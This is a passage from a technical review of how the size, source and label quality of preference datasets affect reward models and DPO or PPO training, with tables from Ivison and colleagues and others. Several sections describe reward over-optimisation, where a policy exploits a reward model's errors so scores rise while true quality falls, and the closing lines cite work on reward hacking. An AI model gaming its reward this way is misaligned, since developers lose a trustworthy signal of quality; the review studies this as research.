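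For most datasets and most sections of RewardBench, adding pairs did not raise the score, and sometimes it lowered it. The datasets' rankings mostly stayed the same regardless of how much of each the researchers used. UltraFeedback led on chat at every size, SafeRLHF led on safety and HH-RLHF led on reasoning. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues don't name the task when they report this, but it must be safety, since HH-RLHF was ahead on reasoning. The result shows that a small dataset can be far better for its own purpose, but it doesn't show that SafeRLHF is better overall.

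This makes sense if additional pairs from one source mostly repeat the same kinds of judgement. Another 50,000 conversations about recipes and cover letters will help a reward model predict how the same crowdworkers would judge similar conversations, but they contain little about when to refuse a dangerous request. Skywork-Reward-V2 later reported a similar limit when uncurated pairs were added.

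The reward models were small, even for 2024, which weakens the result. Shen and colleagues remark, in their tests of label noise, that most of their models were too weak on hard chat and reasoning to show differences properly. A flat line on those sections may only mean that the models could not do the task at any dataset size. The safety and chat results are more convincing, because the same datasets gave the best scores across models of very different sizes.

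Shen and colleagues also cite a contrary case, Llama 2, whose reward models were still becoming more accurate with 2.9 million comparisons. But Meta kept switching to comparisons of its latest models' responses, so the data changed in kind as it grew.

### What the trained policy gains

Developers use a reward model to select responses or train the assistant, so users see its effect on responses rather than its accuracy. Even a modest reward model can improve those responses considerably. Nakano and colleagues trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons and had it choose the best of 64 answers from their largest model. People preferred the chosen answers to the model's ordinary ones 68% of the time.

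A simple calculation shows how a reward model's accuracy affects the quality of the responses it selects. Suppose the true quality of a model's responses to a prompt follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent random error of the same size. This reward model ranks two random responses correctly 75% of the time. If it picks the best of 16 responses, the chosen response's true quality is on average 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, while a perfect reward model would average 1.77. Raising accuracy to 76%, roughly what Bai and colleagues got from doubling their data, raises the average from 1.25 to 1.29.

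The winner's score in the first case averages 2.50, twice its real advantage, because selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. In this simple version, the errors only reduce the gain from selection. With a real reward model, the result can be worse, because a policy in training learns to exploit the model's errors. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation.

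Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with PPO against one reward model, weakening the KL penalty each time so that the policies could move further from the SFT model. They then asked people to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

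Bai and colleagues found a related weakness in their reward models. When they tested only on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. Very good responses are harder to tell apart, have similar scores, and are rare in the training data. Training pushes the policy toward high-scoring responses, so the average held-out accuracy overstates how well the reward model can guide it. More comparisons of mediocre responses would raise the average without helping the reward model much with the high-scoring responses.

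One would expect a larger dataset to postpone over-optimisation, since it leaves fewer gaps in the reward model to exploit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To avoid paying people for large numbers of judgements, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained "proxy" reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold reward at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then levelled off and fell.

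With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, they found that the coefficients of this curve varied smoothly enough with the proxy's parameter count to predict the peak gold reward. They also varied the amount of data but found no comparably clean pattern, which left open how far a developer can safely optimise with a given number of pairs.

### A ceiling on what the pairs can buy

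In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed an answer. They start with an idealised model that has a large number of possible responses. Each response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and a random fraction $p$ of the responses are suitable for any given prompt. The developer has $M$ comparisons and can move the policy at most a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point. The starting policy does not depend on the rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. The gain, $\Delta$, is how much more than $\mu$ the improved policy earns.

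One limit on $\Delta$ comes from the KL budget. A standard inequality in information theory says that a policy within $K$ of the starting policy can't gain more than

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t s^2}{2} \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/s$, where it equals $s\sqrt{2K}$. This is the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues had observed.

The other limit comes from the data. Comparisons reveal nothing about responses that never appear in them, so an unseen response is worth $\mu$ as far as anyone can tell. At most $2M$ responses appear in $M$ pairs, and on average no more than $2pM$ of those suit the prompt. At best, the policy can pick the best of these. The best of $m$ draws from a bell curve beats the mean by at most $s\sqrt{2\log m}$ on average, which grows very slowly with $m$. Allowing for the chance that no seen response suits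 the prompt, and combining this with the first limit, gives

$$\Delta \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

If 1% of responses suit a given prompt and the KL budget is large, the gain is at most $2.26s$ with 600 comparisons, $4.00s$ with 150,000, and $4.17s$ with 300,000. Doubling the dataset from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons therefore raises the maximum gain by about 4%.

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get close to this ceiling using a simple tournament. The tournament takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compares every pair once, which uses no more than $M$ comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, this gives a complete ranking of 774 responses, and the policy picks the highest-ranked one that suits the prompt. The logarithm of a square root is half the original logarithm, so for large datasets the tournament comes within a factor of about 1.4 of the ceiling. It also works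 with noisy labels if each response is ranked by its share of wins, but the dataset has to be larger for the errors to average out.

The formula suggests how far to optimise. If $K$ is much smaller than $\log(pM)$, the developer has collected more comparisons than the policy can exploit. If $K$ is much larger, the policy goes beyond what the comparisons can support and risks over-optimisation. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is close to $\log N - 1$ when $N$ is large. Doubling the data therefore justifies sampling between about 1.4 and 2 times as many candidates, depending on whether the tournament or the ceiling is the better guide.

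### Testing the square-root-log law

Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter model, and split these into 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 pairs labeled by the gold model. Each proxy selected from N responses to each of 128 new prompts, with N as high as 8,192. The researchers recorded the gold reward of the selected responses at many values of N and kept the highest.

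For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted peak gold reward with an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ and 0.571 for growth in proportion to $M$. A plain logarithm reached 0.990, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from the square-root-log form. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the plain logarithm fitted these proxies slightly better, at 0.954 against 0.951. The square-root-log form fitted the larger proxies better, by margins such as 0.970 against 0.963.

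A developer planning a dataset of this size can ignore the difference. The table shows what percentage of the total gain between 600 and 300,000 pairs each curve would have reached at sizes in between, if both curves passed through the same two end points.

| Pairs | Square root of the logarithm | Plain logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 29% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 67% | 63% |
| 150,000 | 90% | 89% |
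| 300,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 3,000,000 (extrapolated) | 130% | 137% |

On either curve, the first tenth of the data produces nearly two thirds of the gain, and the second half produces about a tenth of it. The curves differ noticeably only well beyond 300,000 pairs, where there are no measurements. The experiment is good evidence for strongly diminishing returns, and it rules out quality rising in proportion to the number of pairs. It can't establish the exact relationship, because many formulas would fit ten points on a gently bending curve.

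The results are also somewhat optimistic about what a developer would achieve. The researchers chose the best N using the gold reward, which in practice would require people to judge the output at every setting. They also selected from a fixed model's responses instead of training a policy. Reweighting those responses according to the exact solution of the PPO objective gave the same pattern, but a policy in training can learn to produce responses that its starting model would almost never produce. In addition, a reward model stood in for human annotators, and its preferences are more consistent than those of a crowd. The theory's assumption of a bell curve is less of a concern, because the law still fitted even though gold rewards were visibly lopsided in the four example prompts the researchers inspected.

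### DPO and the number of pairs

Researchers using DPO have to train on several amounts of data and compare the policies, because DPO trains no separate reward model whose accuracy they could track. Bernardelle and Demartini (2024), in *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, pooled three public datasets: one with 7,560 pairs and conversational prompts, one with 12,900 pairs and question-and-answer prompts, and a cleaned UltraFeedback with 63,600 pairs. They set aside a fifth of the pool for evaluation and testing, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the remaining 67,248 pairs. They repeated the experiment three times with different random subsets.

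Improvement was the share of questions on which an AI judge preferred the trained model, minus the share on which it preferred the original. It generally rose with more data, but it dipped at 60% of the data before recovering, and one of the three runs clearly diverged from the other two in the middle of the range. With only three runs, the dip could be chance. If so, chance could easily mislead a developer who trains only once at each size.

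Size did not explain most of the improvement, either. The pooled data gave an average improvement of 15.4 points across the different fractions. UltraFeedback alone never did better than 8.3, even with all 50,880 of its training pairs, more than 60% of the pool contains. The content of the extra sources must have mattered more than their number of pairs, because they made up only a quarter of the pool. It is surprising that such a small share could nearly double the improvement, and the result comes from one base model and one test, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on the figure.

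When the Allen Institute for AI developed Olmo 3, a family of open models released in 2025, it also found that adding more DPO pairs did not reliably produce a better model. It therefore treated dataset size as a hyperparameter, a setting that developers choose by trying several values and keeping the best.

A plausible reason is that, in a single pass through the data, every additional pair also means more training, which takes the policy further from the SFT model. DPO can over-optimise as well. Aouad and colleagues cite 2024 work by Rafailov and others, which found that performance in DPO-like methods rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. A decline after 200,000 pairs may therefore have nothing to do with the quality of the later pairs. The developer might have seen the same decline after training for too long on the first 100,000, and might avoid it with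 a higher $\beta$ or a lower learning rate.

Tuning the dataset size is practical. Training once on each of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the data uses as much data as three full runs. That would take about 30 hours for a model like the 8B Tülu 3, whose final DPO run took 10 hours. Repeating each size with three random subsets, as Bernardelle and Demartini did, raises the total to 90 hours, but without repeats, one size may score best by chance. The best size depends on the model, the mixture and the other training settings, so it has to be found again when any of them changes.

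### Separating size from coverage

In most of these studies, a larger dataset is also a more varied one. Aouad and colleagues enlarged theirs by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each prompt, so their smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and their largest 1,000. A reward model that had seen only two prompts would probably judge 128 new ones poorly. The curve might therefore rise because of the added pairs, the added prompts, or both.

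Larger datasets also meant more training. The reward model received one update for every 600 pairs, so it had only one update with the smallest dataset and 500 with the largest. Part of the early rise may show only that one update is not enough.

Their own data would be enough to separate the first two explanations. A researcher could train on four subsets:

| | 30 pairs per prompt | 300 pairs per prompt |
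|---|---|---|
| **100 prompts** | 3,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
| **1,000 prompts** | 30,000 pairs | 300,000 pairs |

Two of these contain 30,000 pairs but differ tenfold in the number of prompts. If training on the one with 1,000 prompts leads to clearly better choices on new prompts, then prompt coverage matters separately from the number of pairs. Comparing subsets from left to right along a row shows what more pairs add when the prompts stay the same. If they add little, annotators should move on to new prompts instead of judging more answers to old ones. Training the smaller subsets both for one pass and for as many updates as the largest would also help show how much of any difference comes from the additional training.

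The same design works for combined sources. A researcher could keep the total at, say, 30,000 pairs, draw them from one dataset, then three, then eight, and repeat this at 100,000 pairs. Sources differ in their prompts, their judges and the models that wrote the responses, so a gain from adding sources could come from any of these. To test whether the judges were responsible, the researcher could have one judge relabel all the pairs and see whether the gain remained.

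Such a study would need to test trained policies as well as reward models, and to tune the KL penalty separately for each dataset. If Aouad and colleagues are right, a larger dataset lets the policy move further from the SFT model. A single penalty would either constrain the policy with more data too tightly or let the one with less data over-optimise, so the comparison would partly measure how well the penalty suited each dataset.

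## Comparing sources at full size and after downsampling

Cutting a larger dataset down to the size of a smaller one removes the size difference when comparing their sources, but it also shortens training. Ivison and colleagues trained the same model on several datasets, both at full size and after such a cut. The ranking of the sources stayed the same, but scores on individual skills changed by as much as 11 points, and some of that change probably comes from the shorter training rather than from the missing pairs.

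### Fourteen datasets at full size

Every run started from Tülu 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama 2 that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Ivison and colleagues trained it with DPO on one dataset at a time, then tested each result on their eleven benchmarks. Two of the 14 datasets are versions of UltraFeedback. One uses GPT-4's overall score to determine the preferred response, and the other uses the average of GPT-4's scores for separate aspects.

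The averages include factual knowledge and reasoning, which the table omits. Scores for all the datasets were within a point of each other on factual knowledge and ranged from 46.0 to 50.9 on reasoning.

| Source | Dataset | Pairs | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | SFT model, no preference training | – | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
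| Web | SHP-2 | 500,000 | 40.3 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| Web | StackExchange | 500,000 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Human | Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| Human | Chatbot Arena 2023 | 20,465 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Human | AlpacaFarm, human labels | 9,686 | 43.3 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Human | PRM800k | 6,949 | 46.6 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
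| Human | HelpSteer | 9,270 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| Human | HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| Synthetic | AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | 19,465 | 43.4 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| Synthetic | Capybara | 7,563 | 46.4 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
| Synthetic | Orca pairs | 12,859 | 46.0 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| Synthetic | Nectar | 180,099 | 43.2 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
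| Synthetic | UltraFeedback, overall score | 60,908 | 46.5 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Synthetic | UltraFeedback, per-aspect scores | 60,908 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

UltraFeedback with per-aspect scores had the highest average score, 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model. Truthfulness and instruction following accounted for about 85% of that gain. GPT-4 grades two of the three instruction-following tests, which favours datasets that GPT-4 labelled. Leaving instruction following out of the average cuts UltraFeedback's lead over HH-RLHF from 2.9 points to 2.1, so using GPT-4 as both labeller and grader explains only part of the lead.

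Ivison and colleagues conclude that synthetic data, which language models generate, generally beats human and web data. Synthetic datasets do have the highest average score, at 58.6, compared with 57.4 for web datasets and 55.9 for human ones. But the human average is low because of the two Chatbot Arena releases, and the other four human datasets average 57.3. The synthetic lead also depends on two datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, without which the synthetic average is only 57.1. Knowing the specific dataset is therefore more useful to a developer than knowing its type.

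Dataset size is an even poorer guide to the average score. SHP-2, which pairs posts from Reddit and StackExchange, has 72 times as many pairs as PRM800k, which pairs correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, yet both gave an average of 56.9. HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs gave 58.0 and HH-RLHF's 158,530 gave 58.1. Neither improved the SFT model by much more than a point, so their near-tie is less striking than the 17-fold difference in size suggests. Despite the similar averages, HH-RLHF was 5.3 points better on truthfulness, while HelpSteer was better on coding and reasoning.

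HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both score several aspects of each response separately, and Ivison and colleagues think this is why the two datasets do well for their size. The cleanest test is between the two versions of UltraFeedback, which have the same prompts, pool of responses and number of pairs. Averaging the aspect scores instead of using the overall score added 0.7 points.

The quality of the responses seemed to matter less. The researchers sorted the 17 models behind UltraFeedback into three groups by the average score GPT-4 gave them, and built 10,000 pairs from each group. Training on pairs from the strongest group, which includes GPT-4, gave an average of 57.3, compared with 58.1 for the middle group and 57.5 for the weakest.

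Chatbot Arena was the only source that did serious harm. The safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 after training on the 2023 release, and to 58.1 after training on the 2024 release. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic responses. The volunteers may also dislike refusals, which would lower the score because one of the two safety tests checks whether the model declines dangerous requests. The 2023 release ranked fourth of the fourteen datasets on the other five categories, so a developer who didn't test safety would have rated it among the best.

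### What the cut to 60,908 pairs changed

To compare DPO with PPO, Ivison and colleagues ran DPO again on random subsets of 60,908 pairs from StackExchange, HH-RLHF and Nectar. They didn't discuss how the DPO scores had changed, so the following comparison of their two groups of results does not appear in the paper.

| | StackExchange (500,000 → 60,908) | HH-RLHF (158,530 → 60,908) | Nectar (180,099 → 60,908) |
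|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 55.7 → 55.3 | 54.7 → 55.2 | 55.3 → 55.6 |
| Reasoning | 46.8 → 47.8 | 46.0 → 47.6 | 47.8 → 45.8 |
| Coding | 39.6 → 42.4 | 43.6 → 44.2 | 43.2 → 39.0 |
| Truthfulness | 67.4 → 56.2 | 65.6 → 60.0 | 68.2 → 68.1 |
| Safety | 92.6 → 92.0 | 93.1 → 93.4 | 93.1 → 93.3 |
| Instruction following | 44.6 → 46.7 | 45.4 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.4 |
| **Average** | **57.8 → 56.7** | **58.1 → 57.8** | **59.2 → 58.4** |

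StackExchange scored only 1.1 points lower on average after losing 88% of its pairs. Downsampling lowered HH-RLHF's score by 0.3 points and Nectar's by 0.8. Across the three datasets, these drops correspond to an average gain of about 0.2 to 0.6 points each time a dataset doubles in size. The ranking stayed the same, with UltraFeedback first, then Nectar, HH-RLHF and StackExchange. UltraFeedback's lead over StackExchange grew from 3.2 points at full size to 4.3 after downsampling, so a shortage of pairs does not explain StackExchange's lower score.

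Some category scores changed much more than the averages. With most of its data removed, StackExchange lost its entire gain in truthfulness and ended slightly below the SFT model, while its other five categories improved by about a point on average. HH-RLHF followed the same pattern on a smaller scale, losing 5.6 points of truthfulness and gaining a little in every other category.

The difference between the full and downsampled StackExchange runs looks more like an effect of shorter training than of lost information. Ivison and colleagues always made three passes through the data with DPO, so the full run processed 1.5 million examples and the subset run about 183,000. The longer run moved both scores further from the SFT model's, raising truthfulness by 10.8 points and lowering coding by 5.5. The shorter run lowered truthfulness by 0.4 points and coding by 2.7.

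Another experiment in the same paper shows that longer training can improve some skills while others decline, even when the data stays the same. In one PPO run that made three passes over the same prompts, scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions, peaked halfway through the first pass. Scores on grade-school mathematics peaked at the end of that pass, and AlpacaEval 2 scores were still rising after it.

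Nectar doesn't fit the explanation. Downsampling it left truthfulness unchanged and lowered the coding score by 4.2 points, so the shorter run ended further from the SFT model on coding than the longer one. The subset may have lacked data that had protected coding performance, or the drop may be due to chance, since each figure comes from a single reported run.

### What equal size leaves open

Downsampling is better suited to comparing sources than to measuring the effect of dataset size. When researchers compare StackExchange with Nectar at 60,908 pairs each, with three passes over the data, both runs have the same number of training steps. That makes it a fair test of which source is more useful at that size. Comparing StackExchange at 500,000 pairs with StackExchange at 60,908 keeps the source fixed but changes the amount of training eightfold. Because the learning rate rises during the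 first tenth of each run and falls over the rest, the short run is also not equivalent to stopping the long one early.

Two sources with the same number of pairs can still contain different amounts of information. UltraFeedback's prompts come from several earlier collections, including instruction datasets, user conversations and questions with false premises, while StackExchange's come only from question-and-answer sites. When Ivison and colleagues trained on one of UltraFeedback's collections at a time, each produced the best result in at least one category. Matching the number of pairs doesn't remove the difference in variety between the two sources. A developer might reasonably want to keep that difference, because variety is part of what makes one source better than another, but then we can't tell from the result whether UltraFeedback did better because of its prompts or because of GPT-4's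 labels.

The training settings may also have favoured some datasets. Ivison and colleagues tried three learning rates and three values of $\beta$ in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, then used the best settings for all runs. They did not tune separately for StackExchange or Nectar at either size. With 500,000 pairs, a higher $\beta$ or fewer passes through the data might have kept the gain in truthfulness without the loss in coding.

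Chance also affects what a downsampled dataset contains. A random draw of 60,908 pairs keeps the shares of common topics in a large dataset almost unchanged. If 5% of StackExchange pairs were about cooking, the share in the subset would typically be within 0.1 percentage points of that. Rare topics are less predictable. For example, a topic with 200 pairs in the full dataset would keep about 24, give or take five.

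Randomness in training is probably a bigger problem. The paper gives two different averages, 62.2 and 61.7, for PPO on UltraFeedback with the same settings. If that half-point gap is typical, HH-RLHF's loss of 0.3 points could easily be noise. StackExchange's loss of 11.2 points in truthfulness is much less likely to be noise.

The choice of datasets creates a subtler bias. The researchers included StackExchange in the second round because it had scored highest among the web datasets. A top-scoring dataset is more likely than average to have had a lucky run, so its score would tend to fall when they trained again, even on the same number of pairs.

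The choice of a common size matters as well. At 60,908 pairs, UltraFeedback keeps everything it has, and its score in the comparison is simply its full-size result. The experiments on parts of UltraFeedback happen to allow a rough comparison at a smaller size:

| Dataset or part of a dataset | Pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| UltraFeedback, strongest models only | 10,000 | 57.3 |
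| UltraFeedback, weakest models only | 10,000 | 57.5 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| UltraFeedback, middle models only | 10,000 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback, Evol-Instruct prompts only | 10,000 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback, UltraChat prompts only | 9,929 | 58.6 |

At full size, UltraFeedback beat HelpSteer by 3 points. At about 10,000 pairs, that lead disappears, and HelpSteer scores in the middle of the range for the UltraFeedback subsets. Each subset draws on only one group of models or one collection of prompts, though, and a random sample of 10,000 pairs would mix all of them and might score higher. Still, UltraFeedback's lead over HelpSteer seems to depend considerably on its size or breadth, while its lead over StackExchange, HH-RLHF and Nectar clearly doesn't depend on having more pairs.

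### A better design

A researcher could fix both the uneven amount of training and the reliance on single runs. They could take UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF, Nectar and StackExchange, draw three random subsets of each at 9,000, 18,000 and 54,000 pairs, and train on every subset in two ways. One set of runs would make three passes over each subset, as Ivison and colleagues did, and the other would process the same total number of examples whatever the subset's size.

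| Pairs in the subset | Examples processed in three passes | Passes needed to process 162,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 27,000 | 18 |
| 18,000 | 54,000 | 9 |
| 54,000 | 162,000 | 3 |

If training on 18,000 pairs for nine passes restored StackExchange's gain in truthfulness, the amount of training would be the likely cause of its loss. Otherwise, the missing pairs themselves would matter. The test would be harder to interpret at 9,000 pairs, because a model that sees each pair 18 times may memorise it. Saving copies of the model during training would help, because the researcher could then compare copies with the same KL divergence from the SFT model, however they were trained.

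The three subsets would show how much results vary by chance, but they would understate that variation for UltraFeedback. Two random subsets of 54,000 pairs from its 60,908 would share almost 90% of their pairs, so their results would agree more closely than those from two independent samples. HelpSteer could be included only at the smallest size, and its three subsets would be nearly identical.

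This comes to 60 runs, since the two methods are the same at 54,000 pairs. DPO on UltraFeedback took Ivison and colleagues nine hours, and at that rate the whole design would take about two weeks on the same cluster of Google TPUs. For comparison, one pass through their procedure with all 500,000 StackExchange pairs would take about three days.

If the half-point gap between the two PPO results is a fair guide to the noise, three runs of each kind would still leave differences of less than about 0.6 points uncertain. Confirming a loss as small as HH-RLHF's would take about eleven runs at each size. These estimates are crude because they rest on a single pair of results, but they suggest that many published differences between datasets are too small to interpret.

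### DPO and PPO on the same subsets

Ivison and colleagues used the subsets for their original purpose, training a reward model on each one and then running PPO with prompts from the same dataset. They also included all 20,465 pairs of the 2023 Chatbot Arena release, because it was already smaller than the target size.

| Dataset | Average, DPO → PPO | Coding, DPO → PPO | Truthfulness, DPO → PPO | Safety, DPO → PPO |
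|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 → 57.3 | 42.4 → 46.4 | 56.2 → 54.2 | 92.0 → 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 → 55.9 | 45.9 → 46.4 | 58.5 → 55.8 | 67.3 → 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 → 57.9 | 44.2 → 45.9 | 60.0 → 58.0 | 93.4 → 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 → 58.7 | 39.0 → 45.6 | 68.1 → 60.1 | 93.3 → 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback, per-aspect | 61.0 → 62.2 | 45.9 → 47.7 | 69.3 → 71.5 | 91.9 → 91.8 |

PPO scored higher on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points, which the researchers report as statistically significant. The choice of dataset mattered far more. With each algorithm, the best dataset scored 6.3 points higher than the worst, and the five datasets ranked in the same order.

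PPO improved coding on all five datasets, by 2.9 points on average, but lowered truthfulness on four of them. Its average safety gain of 2.3 points came entirely from Chatbot Arena. On the other four datasets, safety was slightly worse on average with PPO.

The drop in coding score after training on Nectar depended on the algorithm. With the same 60,908-pair subset, the model scored 39.0 on coding after DPO and 45.6 after PPO, half a point above the SFT model. A researcher who tested only DPO might have blamed the data for the drop.

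Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, offer an explanation for DPO's difficulties with data from elsewhere. They describe a case with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The dataset contains one pair, in which the first response beats the second. Writing $a$ and $b$ for the probabilities that the trained policy gives to those two responses, the DPO loss is

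$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss is at its minimum whenever $b = 0$, whatever the value of $a$. A policy that produces the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimizes the DPO loss, although nobody has judged the third response. PPO can't reach this policy because its KL penalty applies to everything the policy writes and would be infinite for a response that the reference model never produces.

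The example is extreme because a real language model gives every response at least a tiny probability. But Xu and colleagues saw a milder version when they trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that response never appeared in the data. Using real preference data, they also found that DPO did better when the pairs resembled the model's own outputs.

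This may be why StackExchange, where people wrote all the responses, gave such poor results with DPO and slightly better ones with PPO. It also suggests another drawback of downsampling. Fewer pairs cover fewer responses, so DPO can more freely move probability towards text that appears in none of them.

DPO and PPO used matching subsets of labelled data, but their training wasn't quite equal. DPO went through the pairs three times and the reward models only once. The reward models updated once for every 512 pairs, so the one for Chatbot Arena had only about 40 updates, compared with about 119 for the others. PPO's policy also learned from new responses it generated. These differences are part of how developers normally use the two algorithms.

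### Five datasets with the same settings

Developers have since replaced Tülu 2's generation of models, and the pattern may not hold on later ones. In November 2025, Djuhera and colleagues compared five DPO datasets on two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, after fine-tuning both on the supervised data from Tülu 3. They then built a filtered mixture called UltraMix from all five datasets. They used 14 benchmarks, which put more weight on knowledge and reasoning than those of Ivison and colleagues and did not include safety tests.

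They kept the training settings constant but not the size of the datasets. Each run made one pass in batches of 128 pairs, so the number of updates followed the number of pairs:

| Dataset | Pairs | Updates | Llama average | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | – | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Tülu 3 preference mix | 272,898 | 2,132 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO | 44,218 | 345 | 52.09 | 58.52 |
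| UltraFeedback | about 60,000 | about 470 | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer2 | about 10,700 | about 83 | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | about 55,000 | about 430 | 50.16 | 58.11 |

ORPO here is a mixture of public preference data, named after a training method. The Tülu 3 mix came first on both main models and on six others with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. But it also gave the two main models about 25 times as many updates as HelpSteer2 did. HelpSteer2's small gains may be due as much to training for only 83 updates as to the quality of its pairs.

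The Tülu 3 mix had other advantages on the two main models. Its developers had designed it for Llama 3.1 after the same supervised fine-tuning, and Djuhera and colleagues took their DPO settings from that project. The six additional models are a better test in this respect, because they had their own fine-tuning and used the settings from their own papers. They are less useful for ranking the runners-up, because the averages for ORPO and UltraFeedback are reversed between the paper's summary and its detailed results for all six.

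The Tülu 3 mix's lead comes partly from its tens of thousands of pairs about obeying explicit constraints, the skill IFEval tests. On Llama, the mix scored 80.35 on IFEval and ORPO scored 71.65. IFEval accounts for a third of the mix's overall lead over ORPO on both Llama and Qwen.

The larger dataset had no consistent advantage in mathematics. The Tülu 3 mix contains roughly 46,000 mathematics pairs by the paper's classification, and ORPO about 13,000. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the absolute number of examples may explain why the Tülu 3 mix did better in mathematics. The mix scored higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 2.3 points on Llama and 1.2 on Qwen, but ORPO scored higher with both models on GSM8K, a set of easier grade-school problems.

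ORPO, UltraFeedback and Code-Preference-Pairs each contain between about 44,000 and 60,000 pairs, which is close enough for a rough comparison of sources. Their averages span 1.9 points on Llama but only 0.4 on Qwen, so the choice of source mattered much more on Llama. ORPO came first on both models despite having the fewest pairs.

Code-Preference-Pairs improved both Llama and Qwen by about 12 points on the coding test HumanEval. On Llama, the average of the twelve non-coding benchmarks fell by 1.6 points, with a drop of almost 10 points on a test of school science questions. On Qwen, the same pairs and settings left that average unchanged. A developer with a model like Qwen could add the dataset with little apparent loss outside coding, while one with a model like Llama would need to limit its share or balance it with other data.

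Djuhera and colleagues report no runs with the datasets cut to the same size. A random subset of 44,218 pairs from the Tülu 3 mix would match ORPO in the number of pairs and updates, and would take about a sixth as long to train on as the whole mix. If the subset still beat ORPO, the mix's advantage would come from its contents. If it fell behind, developers could get more from ORPO's pairs in a short run, and the Tülu 3 mix's advantage would come mainly from its size.

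## What wrong and inconsistent labels do

Random labelling errors mostly weaken a reward model's preferences, while biases that labellers share make it favour the wrong responses. Accuracy scores can fail to reveal either problem, and a reward model that ranks most test pairs correctly can still train a bad policy.

### Why a label can look wrong

A tired annotator who clicks at random between the brisk and the warm reply to the nervous speaker will sometimes record the opposite of what they think, and a bot that clicks at random has the same effect. These flips don't depend on what the replies contain. Random clicks are right half the time, so a dataset in which 20% of the judgements are random clicks has a flip rate of 10%.

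Other errors cluster on hard prompts. In an easy example from *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a 10 a.m. appointment and one reply changes it to 2 p.m. Almost any annotator will reject that reply, but far fewer will notice a false step in the middle of a long proof, so labels on mathematics prompts may have a much higher error rate than the dataset as a whole. Researchers call this pattern instance-dependent noise. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulates it by computing a flip probability from each pair's features and reversing the label wherever that probability exceeds a threshold.

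Systematic bias pushes labeling errors in one direction, as when annotators habitually choose the longer of two equally good answers. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* that noisy annotation, combined with neural networks' tendency to rely on superficial cues, produces reward models that policies can exploit.

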